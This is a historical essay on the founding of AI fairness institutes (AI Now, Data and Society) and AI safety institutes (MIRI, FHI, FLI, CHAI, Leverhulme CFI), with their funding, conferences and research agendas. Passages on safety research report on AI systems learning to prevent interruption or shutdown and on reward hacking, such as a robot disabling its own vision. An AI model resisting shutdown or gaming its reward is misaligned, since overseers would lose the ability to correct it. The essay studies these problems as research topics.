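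New York University launched the AI Now Institute on 15 November 2017, four months after the announcement. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* lists six partner schools, including law, business and education. Crawford and Whittaker joined the Department of Technology, Culture and Society at Tandon, the university's engineering school, rather than a computer science department. The institute's advisory board included a California Supreme Court justice, the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a former technology official from the Obama administration, and Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist behind *Fairness Through Awareness*. NYU called the institute the first of its kind, although the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, with a wider remit, had opened a year earlier.

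The ACLU was AI Now's first partner. Whittaker said at the launch that the ACLU and other civil society groups would help the institute understand the communities AI affected most. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, had been legislative counsel at the ACLU's New York affiliate, according to the NYU Bernstein Conference's *Rashida Richardson AI Now* (2019). AI Now's two founders also wrote for the ACLU's website.

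In July 2017 Crawford and Whittaker had named four research areas: bias and inclusion, labour change and automation, basic rights and liberties, and "critical infrastructure and safety". The last might have given AI Now a subject in common with the safety community, though the name suggests failures in power supply or transport more than superintelligence. Little seems to have come of it. The founders mentioned it only briefly in their talk, saying that operators in nuclear power plants can trust automated systems too much and that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wanted a National Algorithm Safety Board. A few months later, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) gave the other three areas a chapter each and devoted its fourth chapter to ethics and governance.

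In December 2018, Whittaker and colleagues still listed "safety and critical infrastructure" as a core area, but again without a chapter on it. They did include a section on "infrastructural thinking", which covered the materials, data and labour needed to make AI. They counted deaths caused by autonomous cars among the year's scandals, but opposed a national AI safety body because they thought it would lack expertise in particular sectors. They preferred specialised regulators, modelled on the American agencies for aviation and road traffic, which exist largely to keep people safe. They thus treated safety as a matter for people who knew aircraft or cars, rather than as a general property of AI. A lack of specialists probably also held the area back, since AI Now's main partner and most of its advisers came from law and civil rights. The AI Now Institute returned to the subject much later,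 and now has a senior adviser for safety and security.

### Algorithmic Impact Assessments

AI Now's most concrete proposal concerned government. In February 2018, the institute published a short plan for a task force that New York City was about to appoint on its use of automated decisions, the first in the United States. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) set out the full version in April. The idea came from the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies must prepare before they act. Reisman and colleagues conceded that these had not stopped environmental damage, but observers credited the statements with making agencies more sensitive to it.

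Suppose a city's education department wants software that rates its teachers. Before committing to the software, the department publishes its definition of an "automated decision system". A very broad definition would force it to assess a spell-checker, and a very narrow one might leave out the program that assigns children to schools. European data protection law defines automated profiling in terms of individuals, so that definition would miss police software that forecasts crime by location.

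The department then tells the public what the new software is for, whom it affects, how staff may use it and when it will start, and gives similar information about systems it already has. It does this however it obtained the software. The data company Palantir had given New Orleans a predictive policing system for free, so the city council had little chance to notice it. After a journalist revealed the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract lapse.

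Next the department assesses the software itself, looking for errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and consults those communities about remedies. Reisman and colleagues asked agencies to consider two sorts of harm. They called redlining a harm of allocation because it withholds mortgages. Google's photo service caused a harm of representation when it labelled pictures of black people "gorillas", which demeaned a whole group without denying anyone a loan or a job. The assessment also has to cover the people around the software, such as the head teachers who would read the ratings.

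The department must also plan how outside researchers will examine the system once it is running, for instance within six months. An explanation of one decision is often not enough. Nobody could have learned from a single police stop in New York that more than 80 per cent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were black or Latino. Researchers would publish their results, the department would keep a public log of who had access, and affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted. Vendors would have to give up trade secrecy at least over how they had tested the software and whether it affected groups differently.

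Members of the public could then comment. If the department ignored a serious problem or hid a system, they could complain to an oversight body or go to court, and possibly stop the purchase. The department would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years, with only a light update if nothing important had changed. European data protection rules, by contrast, did not require organisations to publish their assessments or open their systems to outside researchers.

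Reisman and colleagues knew that agencies might treat the assessment as a formality. They also warned that external auditing could become an unpaid burden on researchers and communities, while in-house auditors might be captured by their employers' interests. They suggested an independent oversight office and funding for auditors. These remedies matter more than their place near the end of the report suggests, because the agency writes the definition and assesses its own systems, so the plan depends on outsiders with the time and funds to object.

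Governments took up the idea in different forms. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* notes that Canada came to require its agencies to complete a checklist-style assessment, which is close to what Reisman and colleagues had feared. In the United States, a 2019 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have extended assessments to companies with many users.

### Independence from the companies

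A researcher whose employer sells AI may avoid studying that employer's products without anyone telling her to. The founders of both institutes worked for such companies. On the 2018 report, Crawford listed Microsoft and Whittaker listed Google as affiliations alongside AI Now. boyd was president of Data and Society's board while she worked for Microsoft. One of that institute's first fellows, Lani Cossette, was a senior Microsoft attorney who studied entrepreneurs offering alternatives to targeted advertising. The subject was legitimate, but it was far more awkward for Google than for Microsoft.

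According to InfluenceWatch, AI Now's past funders include Microsoft Research and DeepMind. InfluenceWatch is a conservative watchdog that also objects to the left-leaning foundations that fund Data and Society, so its judgements warrant some caution. However, AI Now itself refers to past or present corporate ties.

The published work is evidence against direct control. In the 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues criticised Google's work on a military drone programme and recommended protection for employees who refuse such projects. Whittaker was also helping to organise protests inside Google that year. The report also called for outside experts to audit companies' key systems and publish the results, whereas impact assessments applied to public agencies and left most of the companies' own business alone. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, because nobody can list the studies that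 the institutes might have done with other funders and employers.

Data and Society acknowledges that relying on donors puts its integrity at risk. Microsoft made its last grant to the institute in 2017, and boyd kept her post at the company afterward. Since January 2020 the institute has had a formal gift policy, under which it refuses anonymous donations and money from donors who might appear to influence its work. It also publishes the names of those who give more than $10,000. The published criteria do not exclude companies as such.

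AI Now later went further. After Google ousted the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Whittaker, who had left the company, predicted a clearer split between institutes like hers and research inside companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when Google ousted Timnit Gebru*. AI Now has operated as an independent organisation since mid-2022 and accepts no corporate donations. It says it has never let a funder or host institution dictate its subjects or influence its findings.

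## The AI safety institutes: MIRI, FHI, FLI, CHAI and Leverhulme CFI

The founders of Data and Society and AI Now wanted a home for social research. Safety researchers wanted their own institutes because they believed that hardly anyone in any department was working on how to control machines more capable than people, and that academics avoided the subject for fear of looking foolish.

### The case for new institutions

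In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), the FHI director Nick Bostrom said that serious academics did not want to be confused with the cranks, science fiction writers and occasional retired physicist who had traditionally occupied the topic of AI safety. Mainstream researchers had been unenthusiastic about it. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, convened a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Most of those present doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself so fast that it leaves human intelligence far behind. They concluded that near-term problems deserved the attention. Bart Selman of Cornell, one of the organisers, remembered the mood as "it's all academic".

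Bostrom also suspected that learning to control a superintelligence could take longer than building one, in which case researchers who waited until such a machine was close would start too late. His book *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to protect them, and who go looking for an egg before working out how to tame an owl. When Bostrom polled AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. The poll was unscientific, but if that estimate was right, researchers had about 35 years to solve the control problem, whose difficulty was unknown.

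Bostrom's argument about the stakes did most to set his priorities. If humanity's survival would allow 10²⁰ future lives, to take an illustrative figure, then lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of one per cent (10⁻¹¹) would save, on average, 10²⁰ × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁹ lives, or a billion people. By this measure, almost any present harm, whether malaria or a biased bail score, matters less. But the result depends on giving people who may never exist the same weight as the living, and on trusting tiny probabilities that nobody can check. Bostrom knew that such calculations can badly mislead, and had written a dialogue in which a mugger from another dimension uses similar reasoning on the philosopher Pascal.

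Many prominent AI researchers thought all this implausible or a distraction. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied with an example from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, was annoyed by it, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out walking. The history of AI gave less support to Russell's argument, since in the 1950s one of the field's founders had expected machines of human intelligence "in a visible future".

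Etzioni's better objection to Russell was that the work could not yet be done well, though he did not claim to know that Russell was wrong about the date. Decades earlier, he had considered the same questions and decided they were too remote to think about productively. The new institutes were in effect a bet that researchers could already do useful work on them.

### MIRI and FHI

MIRI was still a very small organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a record of work the institute funded, lists nine participants at MIRI's August 2016 workshop for its staff and regular collaborators. Seven were from MIRI and two from the University of California, Berkeley. Most of their research was mathematics.

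One problem they studied concerns a machine that improves its own program. A cautious designer might let it install a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. However, a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that no consistent and sufficiently powerful proof system can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe, so the machine cannot fully trust a successor that reasons the same way it does. MIRI's researchers looked for ways around this obstacle, and in 2016 they published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

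Some safety researchers doubted the whole approach. Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, objected that such proofs need unrealistic assumptions about the world and so prove little. He preferred to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and test each one against experience. He still attended two of MIRI's workshops that summer, which suggests the group tolerated disagreement about method among people who shared its aim.

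FHI, which Oxford closed in 2024, covered a broader range of subjects. When Khatchadourian visited in 2015, its staff were discussing topics from the nature of compromise to the best way to organise an empire in space. He watched half a dozen of them consider whether a continent-wide famine could lead to human extinction. They met in a room named after Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped prevent a nuclear war. Another room was named after Vasili Arkhipov, who talked his submarine captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. Khatchadourian sensed a belief there that a few technically minded people working in obscurity might save the world.

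FHI researchers also did technical work on AI. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. If staff often stop a warehouse robot when it goes out in the rain, it may learn to stay indoors even when they want it outside. A more capable machine might learn to prevent people from stopping it. Armstrong and Orseau showed how certain learning programs could avoid learning from interruptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*, DeepMind's involvement and the press coverage of the paper helped bring such worries into the mainstream.

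Both institutes found people through meetings and personal contacts. In June 2016 they ran a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions. The six workshops that MIRI held between April and August had 8 to 20 participants each. Their topics included how to make AI systems transparent to their users and able to fail gracefully, and how to specify what people want from them.

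Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, was the other main source of recruits and funds. FHI shared its offices with the movement's Centre for Effective Altruism, and the philosopher Toby Ord worked with both. Safety researchers spoke at the movement's conferences and started recruiting early. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that taught methods of clear thinking, received $111,757 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included a workshop for 45 promising AI students. A further $88,050 paid for a summer programme where exceptionally gifted secondary school pupils, such as competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, would study AI and how to choose a career that does a lot of good, with safety research as a leading option.

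A project in this field could run on very little money. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced grants of $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for her research on when human-level AI might arrive. The two grants together would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over.

### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more public-facing than its predecessors. Its founders included Jaan Tallinn, the former DeepMind director, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They were concerned with nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI. According to the *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, speakers at its opening event at MIT in May 2014 included the geneticist George Church and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. An unpaid board did most of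 the administration.

FLI's first large project was a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, three weeks after the first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, including Russell, Selman, Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Well-known AI researchers were therefore involved from the beginning. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge provided the money and organisational support.

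About 80 people came, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that the participants were not usually in the same room, and that somebody had advised him to put Valium in their drinks to prevent fights. The meeting was private. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat what a speaker had said without that speaker's permission. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions that the organisers did not announce the conference until it was over. Privacy presumably made it easier for scientists with reputations to protect to take the subject seriously.

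The programme began with the less contentious matters. On the Saturday morning, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, reviewed AI and the law, and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT reviewed the economics of AI. Two other talks covered the route to human-level AI and the long-term future. A session later that day covered how to share the gains from automation without harming workers. On Sunday the participants discussed whether and when anyone would create human-level AI. They then held a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Shane Legg of DeepMind were on the panel.

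Monday's session on law and ethics was closest to the fairness researchers' subject. Its organisers asked who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, they wrote, the manufacturers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of thank-you notes. They also listed crimes committed with AI and the ethics of military and financial systems. They did not mention discrimination, although the White House had warned of it eight months earlier.

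After the meeting, FLI published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders signed it, as did research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the letter and its attached list of research priorities reflected many of the views of those at the conference, who had discussed both short-term and long-term issues. This was a great change from the sceptical conclusion at Asilomar six years earlier, in 2009. Tegmark's diplomacy was only part of the reason, since deep learning had also made rapid progress in those years.

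### Musk's gift and the first grants

Musk then promised FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He cited researchers' support as his reason in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that FLI soon invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million. Nearly 300 applicants responded, including academics who might once have mocked AI safety research. In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams, roughly one in eight.

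Accounts differ on the grant round's total. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced about $7 million, and its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million. This is close to the planned $6 million plus the $1,186,000 added by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with roots in effective altruism. FLI's later page on the programme gives $6.5 million, perhaps because some awards changed afterwards.

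FLI had expected to spend about half of the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest in equal parts on education and on law, ethics and economics. It gave priority to research that would help even if AI came to exceed its current abilities greatly. An applicant could study a near-term problem, but the solution had to be a likely first step towards a long-term one. Sorting the 37 projects by their summaries gives roughly this picture, though some could belong in two rows:

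| Kind of project | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 24 | Dietterich: systems that act cautiously when they meet something their designers never imagined |
| Law, ethics and economics | 5 | Asaro: who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm |
| Forecasting and choice of priorities | 3 | Baum: the steps by which people might build a superintelligence |
| Conferences and education | 4 | Vardi: a meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work |
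| Policy centre | 1 | Bostrom: a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on the long-term effects of AI |

Some of these projects shared subjects with the FAT/ML workshops. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make AI systems explain themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Explanations for Complex AI Systems*. Her examples were robots and autopilots, and the explanations were mainly for their users. An accountability researcher would more often have wanted a system to explain itself to someone it had refused a loan. Peter Asaro's project was about law, but it dealt with compensation for harm caused by autonomous machines. FLI's call also included the question of how far society should protect privacy as AI became better at interpreting surveillance footage, emails and shopping habits.

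No project was about unequal treatment of different groups. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University came closest with a proposal to teach machines to make moral judgements. He hoped that people who compared their judgements with the machine's might notice mistakes such as partiality.

Two other projects could have provided a technical link between the fields. Percy Liang of Stanford and Brian Ziebart both studied how systems behave in conditions unlike those in their training data, where they may give confident but wrong answers without anyone noticing. A lender's system can make much the same error about an ethnic minority with few records in its database. But Liang's example was a self-driving car in a natural disaster. The method could have served either field, but the applicants were writing for a funder interested in advanced AI.

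The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom's policy centre. Khatchadourian reported that FHI was also helping FLI evaluate proposals. FLI had promised confidential review by recognised experts, and there is no evidence that FHI judged its own application. But the field was so small that the same people were bound to be organisers, reviewers and recipients. Daniel Dewey, for instance, helped FLI run the competition and then became the programme officer for AI risks at Open Philanthropy.

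FLI's researchers had some contact with the fairness community. Two of them, Asaro and Veloso, took part in the first AI Now symposium in July 2016.

### Asilomar, January 2017

FLI held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where Horvitz had held the sceptical meeting of 2009. Horvitz had chosen the site because biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research. About 160 people attended FLI's conference, twice as many as in Puerto Rico. They agreed on a list of principles for the development of AI, which FLI then published. FLI's leaders took the meeting as confirmation that safety was now part of mainstream AI research.

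Musk and Bostrom attended, as did Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reports that all three of CSER's founders spoke or sat on panels. People from FHI and the new Leverhulme centre also came, and CSER called both "sister organisations". The meeting was again private and by invitation, whereas anyone could submit a paper to FAT/ML. In January 2019, FLI held a third conference, in Puerto Rico, and the fairness community met in Atlanta.

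### CHAI at Berkeley

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.5 million over five years, and FLI and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, also contributed. Unlike MIRI, which had worked for years outside the university system, CHAI was part of a leading computer science department. Its founding investigators included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh at the University of Michigan. Most of the investigators were computer scientists, and the main exception was Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist.

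Russell had already described the central idea in his proposal to FLI. Designers normally give a machine a fixed goal, and a mistake in that goal becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. He wanted the machine to start out unsure of what people want and to learn it by watching them. The machine would have to allow for human weakness. For example, he pointed out that it should not conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they do not care about curing it.

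A simple calculation shows why uncertainty might make a machine easier to control. Suppose a robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to its plan pleasing its owner, an outcome worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance to the plan doing harm, worth −10. If it acts at once, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner switches it off whenever the plan is harmful, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot whose goal is to satisfy its owner's wishes therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain of its own judgement, and shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. The example also has only one owner, whereas a decision that affects people who want different things requires somebody to decide whose wishes count and how much.

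### Leverhulme CFI at Cambridge

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had the widest remit of the five. The Leverhulme Trust funded it with £10 million over ten years. Cambridge announced it in December 2015 and opened it in October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking. Huw Price, who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was its academic director. Its partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, where Russell worked. Murray Shanahan, another organiser of the Puerto Rico conference, was at Imperial.

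CFI's founders meant it to study the opportunities and dangers of AI in both the near and the distant future. This departed from FHI's practice, and Bostrom had mixed feelings about combining the two. When Khatchadourian asked him in 2015 about AI researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he answered, "My fear is that it would swallow up the concerns for the longer term." He then conceded that ties to other communities might be useful, since they would make his own subject part of a wider range of work.

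CFI's early projects mostly dealt with either present or long-run questions. One was on value alignment, the problem Russell was pursuing at Berkeley. Another, on trust and transparency, covered systems already in use and was the closest to the fairness researchers' concerns. Other projects covered autonomous weapons, and politics and democracy. A project comparing the minds of humans, animals and machines was not tied to any particular period. CFI therefore brought present and long-run questions together more by housing them in one centre than by combining them in individual projects. Researchers could still work on both. Adrian Weller, who led the work on trust and transparency, had attended the Puerto Rico conference and had an FLI grant to study AI systems that police other AI systems.

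### Lawyers and social scientists

People often describe the safety community as philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists, with few lawyers or social scientists. The lists of names largely support this description, with the important exception that lawyers had places in the programme at FLI's Puerto Rico meeting. FLI named 79 people in its group photograph from the meeting, and the programme identifies at least three of them, about 4 per cent, as lawyers: Calo, David Vladeck of Georgetown University and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel.

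Economists were the exception, as Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson and Ajay Agrawal all spoke or sat on panels, and a whole session dealt with jobs. Sociologists and civil rights advocates had no visible part in the programme, and none of the speakers Cathy O'Neil described from the Montreal workshop three weeks earlier is in the photograph. The participants in MIRI's 2016 workshops came mostly from universities, safety institutes and Google, and worked on topics to which a lawyer would have had little to contribute, such as automated proof and learning algorithms.

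The members knew about the gap. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, received $180,000 from FLI for three workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute near New York. He argued that people working on different parts of the problem were often unaware of one another and so duplicated work. Twenty-five people attended the first in April 2016, and the organisers planned to bring legal scholars and social theorists to the second, with scientists in the majority. In FLI's report on that year, Tegmark wrote that the community "needs to extend into the social sciences" if AI was to improve people's lives as well as work reliably.

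## What the founding documents counted as the problem

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers in both communities published agendas, principles and essays explaining which problems they thought most important. Several gave their reasons for leaving other problems out.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI wrote the narrowest of the safety agendas, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in 2014. They assumed that people would eventually build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and asked what the designers would need to understand beforehand. MIRI's researchers wrote separate papers on the main problems, including how a machine should reason about a world that it is part of, how it could learn what people value, and how to build it so that it does not resist changes to its program. They called a machine that accepts such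 changes "corrigible".

Soares and Fallenstein had little reason to discuss existing software, since they were writing about machines that nobody had built. They also left out disagreement among people, which is more surprising. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that MIRI's research directions do not directly cover AI systems that serve several stakeholders. A designer who solved every problem in the agenda would still have to decide whose interests came first when they conflicted.

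*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016) was the list attached to FLI's open letter of January 2015, which more than 8,000 people signed. Its short-term half deals with economics, law and ethics, and the computer science of reliable systems. The computer science part covers whether engineers built the system right, whether they built the right system, whether outsiders can tamper with it, and whether people can still correct it once it is running. A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the difference between the first two. If it is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. The program works as specified, but the designer chose the wrong goal and should have specified a clean floor instead.

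In the long-term half, Russell and his co-authors asked the same four questions about far more capable machines. The control question, for example, changed from how to hand a car back to its driver to how to switch off a machine that had reason to prevent the shutdown. They justified the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They asked only for a modest budget, which the comparison supports.

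"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" came closest to the fairness researchers' subject in its discussion of jobs. It said that automation might widen the gap between rich and poor, and that the disparity "may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class, and gender". This passage was about people losing work to machines. The paper did not mention algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending or sentencing, though it said its list should not be taken as exhaustive.

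In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make safety a practical subject for people who build machine learning systems. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They illustrated five kinds with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

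- The robot knocks over a vase because its designer rewarded it only for moving a box across the room (negative side effects).
- It earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration).
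- It learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office (distributional shift, a difference between the training conditions and the conditions of use).

The first of these was hard even to define. A designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's present and original states, but then it would also try to undo changes that other people made. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may hurt somebody. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as constant or as always changing.

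In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues had needed a measure of how different two people are, which somebody else had to supply. Amodei and colleagues also needed a measure, in their case of how different two states of the world are, and suggested that a machine might learn it from practice at many tasks. They recognized that the underlying issue was other people's interests, writing: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They did not discuss what to do when some people like a side effect and others don't.

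FLI broadened the subject again with the Asilomar Principles of January 2017. The 23 principles are grouped under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. They cover privacy, human dignity, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, as well as existential risk and self-improving machines. One principle requires any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. That would apply to a bail score, but none of the principles mentions discrimination or bias.

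### Discrimination, responsibility and distraction

The most influential legal text on the fairness side was *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published in the California Law Review in 2016. They examined how an employer who mines data to choose staff can discriminate without meaning to. The employer first has to define a good employee, perhaps as someone who stays for years, and the definition may favour one group. The software then learns from past decisions, which may reflect managers' prejudices, and from records that may describe some groups less fully than others. Even if the definition and the data are sound, the traits that best predict good work may also reveal a person's race or sex.

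American law lets a rejected job applicant challenge a practice that harms a protected group more than others, whatever the employer intended. The employer can reply that the practice is necessary to the business, for instance because it predicts how well people will do the job. Barocas and Selbst worried mainly that data mining supplies this defence almost automatically, because its purpose is to find such predictions. A more accurate program would strengthen that defence. They therefore doubted that better engineering or small changes to the law would be enough, and thought lawmakers might have to reconsider what they meant by discrimination. Their argument concerned ordinary software and existing law, so they did not need to consider what machines might do decades later.

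Barocas also helped write *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, guidance for developers drawn up in 2016 by a group of thirteen that included Diakopoulos and Friedler. It named five principles: responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. According to an extract on The Living Library, "responsibility" meant that somebody in the organisation had the authority to put harm right promptly, not legal liability. Developers would write a statement about their system's social impact and review it at the design stage, before launch and after launch. The statement would cover questions such as who could order changes, how people could correct wrong data, and what the "realistic worst case scenarios" were.

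Diakopoulos and colleagues began from the premise that a human is ultimately responsible for what an algorithm does, so nobody may use the algorithm as an excuse. Safety researchers could have agreed with that as a moral rule, but they worried about a machine that the responsible human could no longer correct, and naming a person to take charge of it would not help. The *Principles* do not cover that case. They also leave out privacy and experiments on human subjects, but Diakopoulos and colleagues explained those omissions by saying that others had covered both subjects well.

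AI Now's first report, *The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term*, was limited by its title to the near term. Its main subjects were inequality, labour, health care and ethics. According to Crawford's list of publications, its six authors, including Barocas, submitted it to the White House science office in 2016. That September, Crawford and Whittaker called for a new discipline to measure what current AI systems do to society. According to Boing Boing's *We need a new science of measurement* (2016), they objected that important institutions were adopting AI before anyone had rigorously studied its accuracy or its effects, but did not claim that it made worse decisions than people.

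The next year, Campolo and colleagues turned this complaint into demands. They wanted public agencies in areas such as criminal justice and welfare to stop using systems that outsiders cannot inspect. They wanted companies to test for bias before release, publish their methods, and keep monitoring systems afterwards. They also warned computer scientists against looking for a one-time technical "fix" for fairness. They acknowledged that mass job loss deserved study, but thought it was more urgent to ask how software was already changing the balance of power between workers and managers.

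None of these texts argued against research on superintelligence, but Crawford did in a New York Times essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. She wrote that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", and called them "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Those problems were sexism, racism and other discrimination in systems that already sorted people at work, at home and in court. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men", and that perhaps the biggest threat they could imagine was a machine above them in the food chain. She added that people who already faced bias were already under threat.

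Calling something a distraction implies that the attention or money would otherwise have gone somewhere more useful. Musk's $10 million, the largest sum involved, probably would not have gone to work on bail scores, because he gave it out of concern about advanced AI. Crawford had a stronger case about newspaper coverage and officials' time, which are limited. Her point about affluent white men may help explain why they noticed one danger and overlooked another, but it has no bearing on whether the danger they noticed is real.

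She was more conciliatory four months later, when she and the law professor Ryan Calo published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in the journal Nature. Crawford and Calo still argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems in use. They described three ways of responding to ethical concerns about AI. Companies follow rules and react to scandals, designers consult likely users about their values, and commentators discuss thought experiments. Crawford and Calo put superintelligence in this last group, along with the driverless car that must choose whom to hit. "All three are valuable," they wrote, but even together they were not enough. A thought experiment about whom a car should hit, for example, does not help a city choose between driverless cars and better public transport.

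They proposed a fourth approach, social-systems analysis, in which researchers would follow an AI system from conception to regulation and consider its effects on everyone involved. Their example was software that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always moved these patients straight to intensive care, so the training data rarely recorded them as having needed further care.

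Amodei and colleagues could have classed this as an accident caused by poor training data. They would have looked for a way for software to detect misleading data. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the hospital's guidelines and the insurance policies that had shaped the records. A hospital could use both approaches.

### Two groups of defendants

In their guidance for developers, Diakopoulos and colleagues had recommended calculating a system's error rates separately for different groups. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why these rates can differ even when a score is equally reliable for everybody. She considered a score that labels each defendant as high or low risk, and derived the equation

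FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who were labeled low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who were labeled high-risk.

Suppose a risk score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The score labels 70 per cent of them, or 350, high-risk. These 350 are 70 per cent of everyone labelled high-risk, so 500 people have the label and 150 of them do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 out of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 30 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3. The score labels 210 of the 300 reoffenders high-risk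 and wrongly labels 90 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 13 per cent. People who do not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk if they are in the first group.

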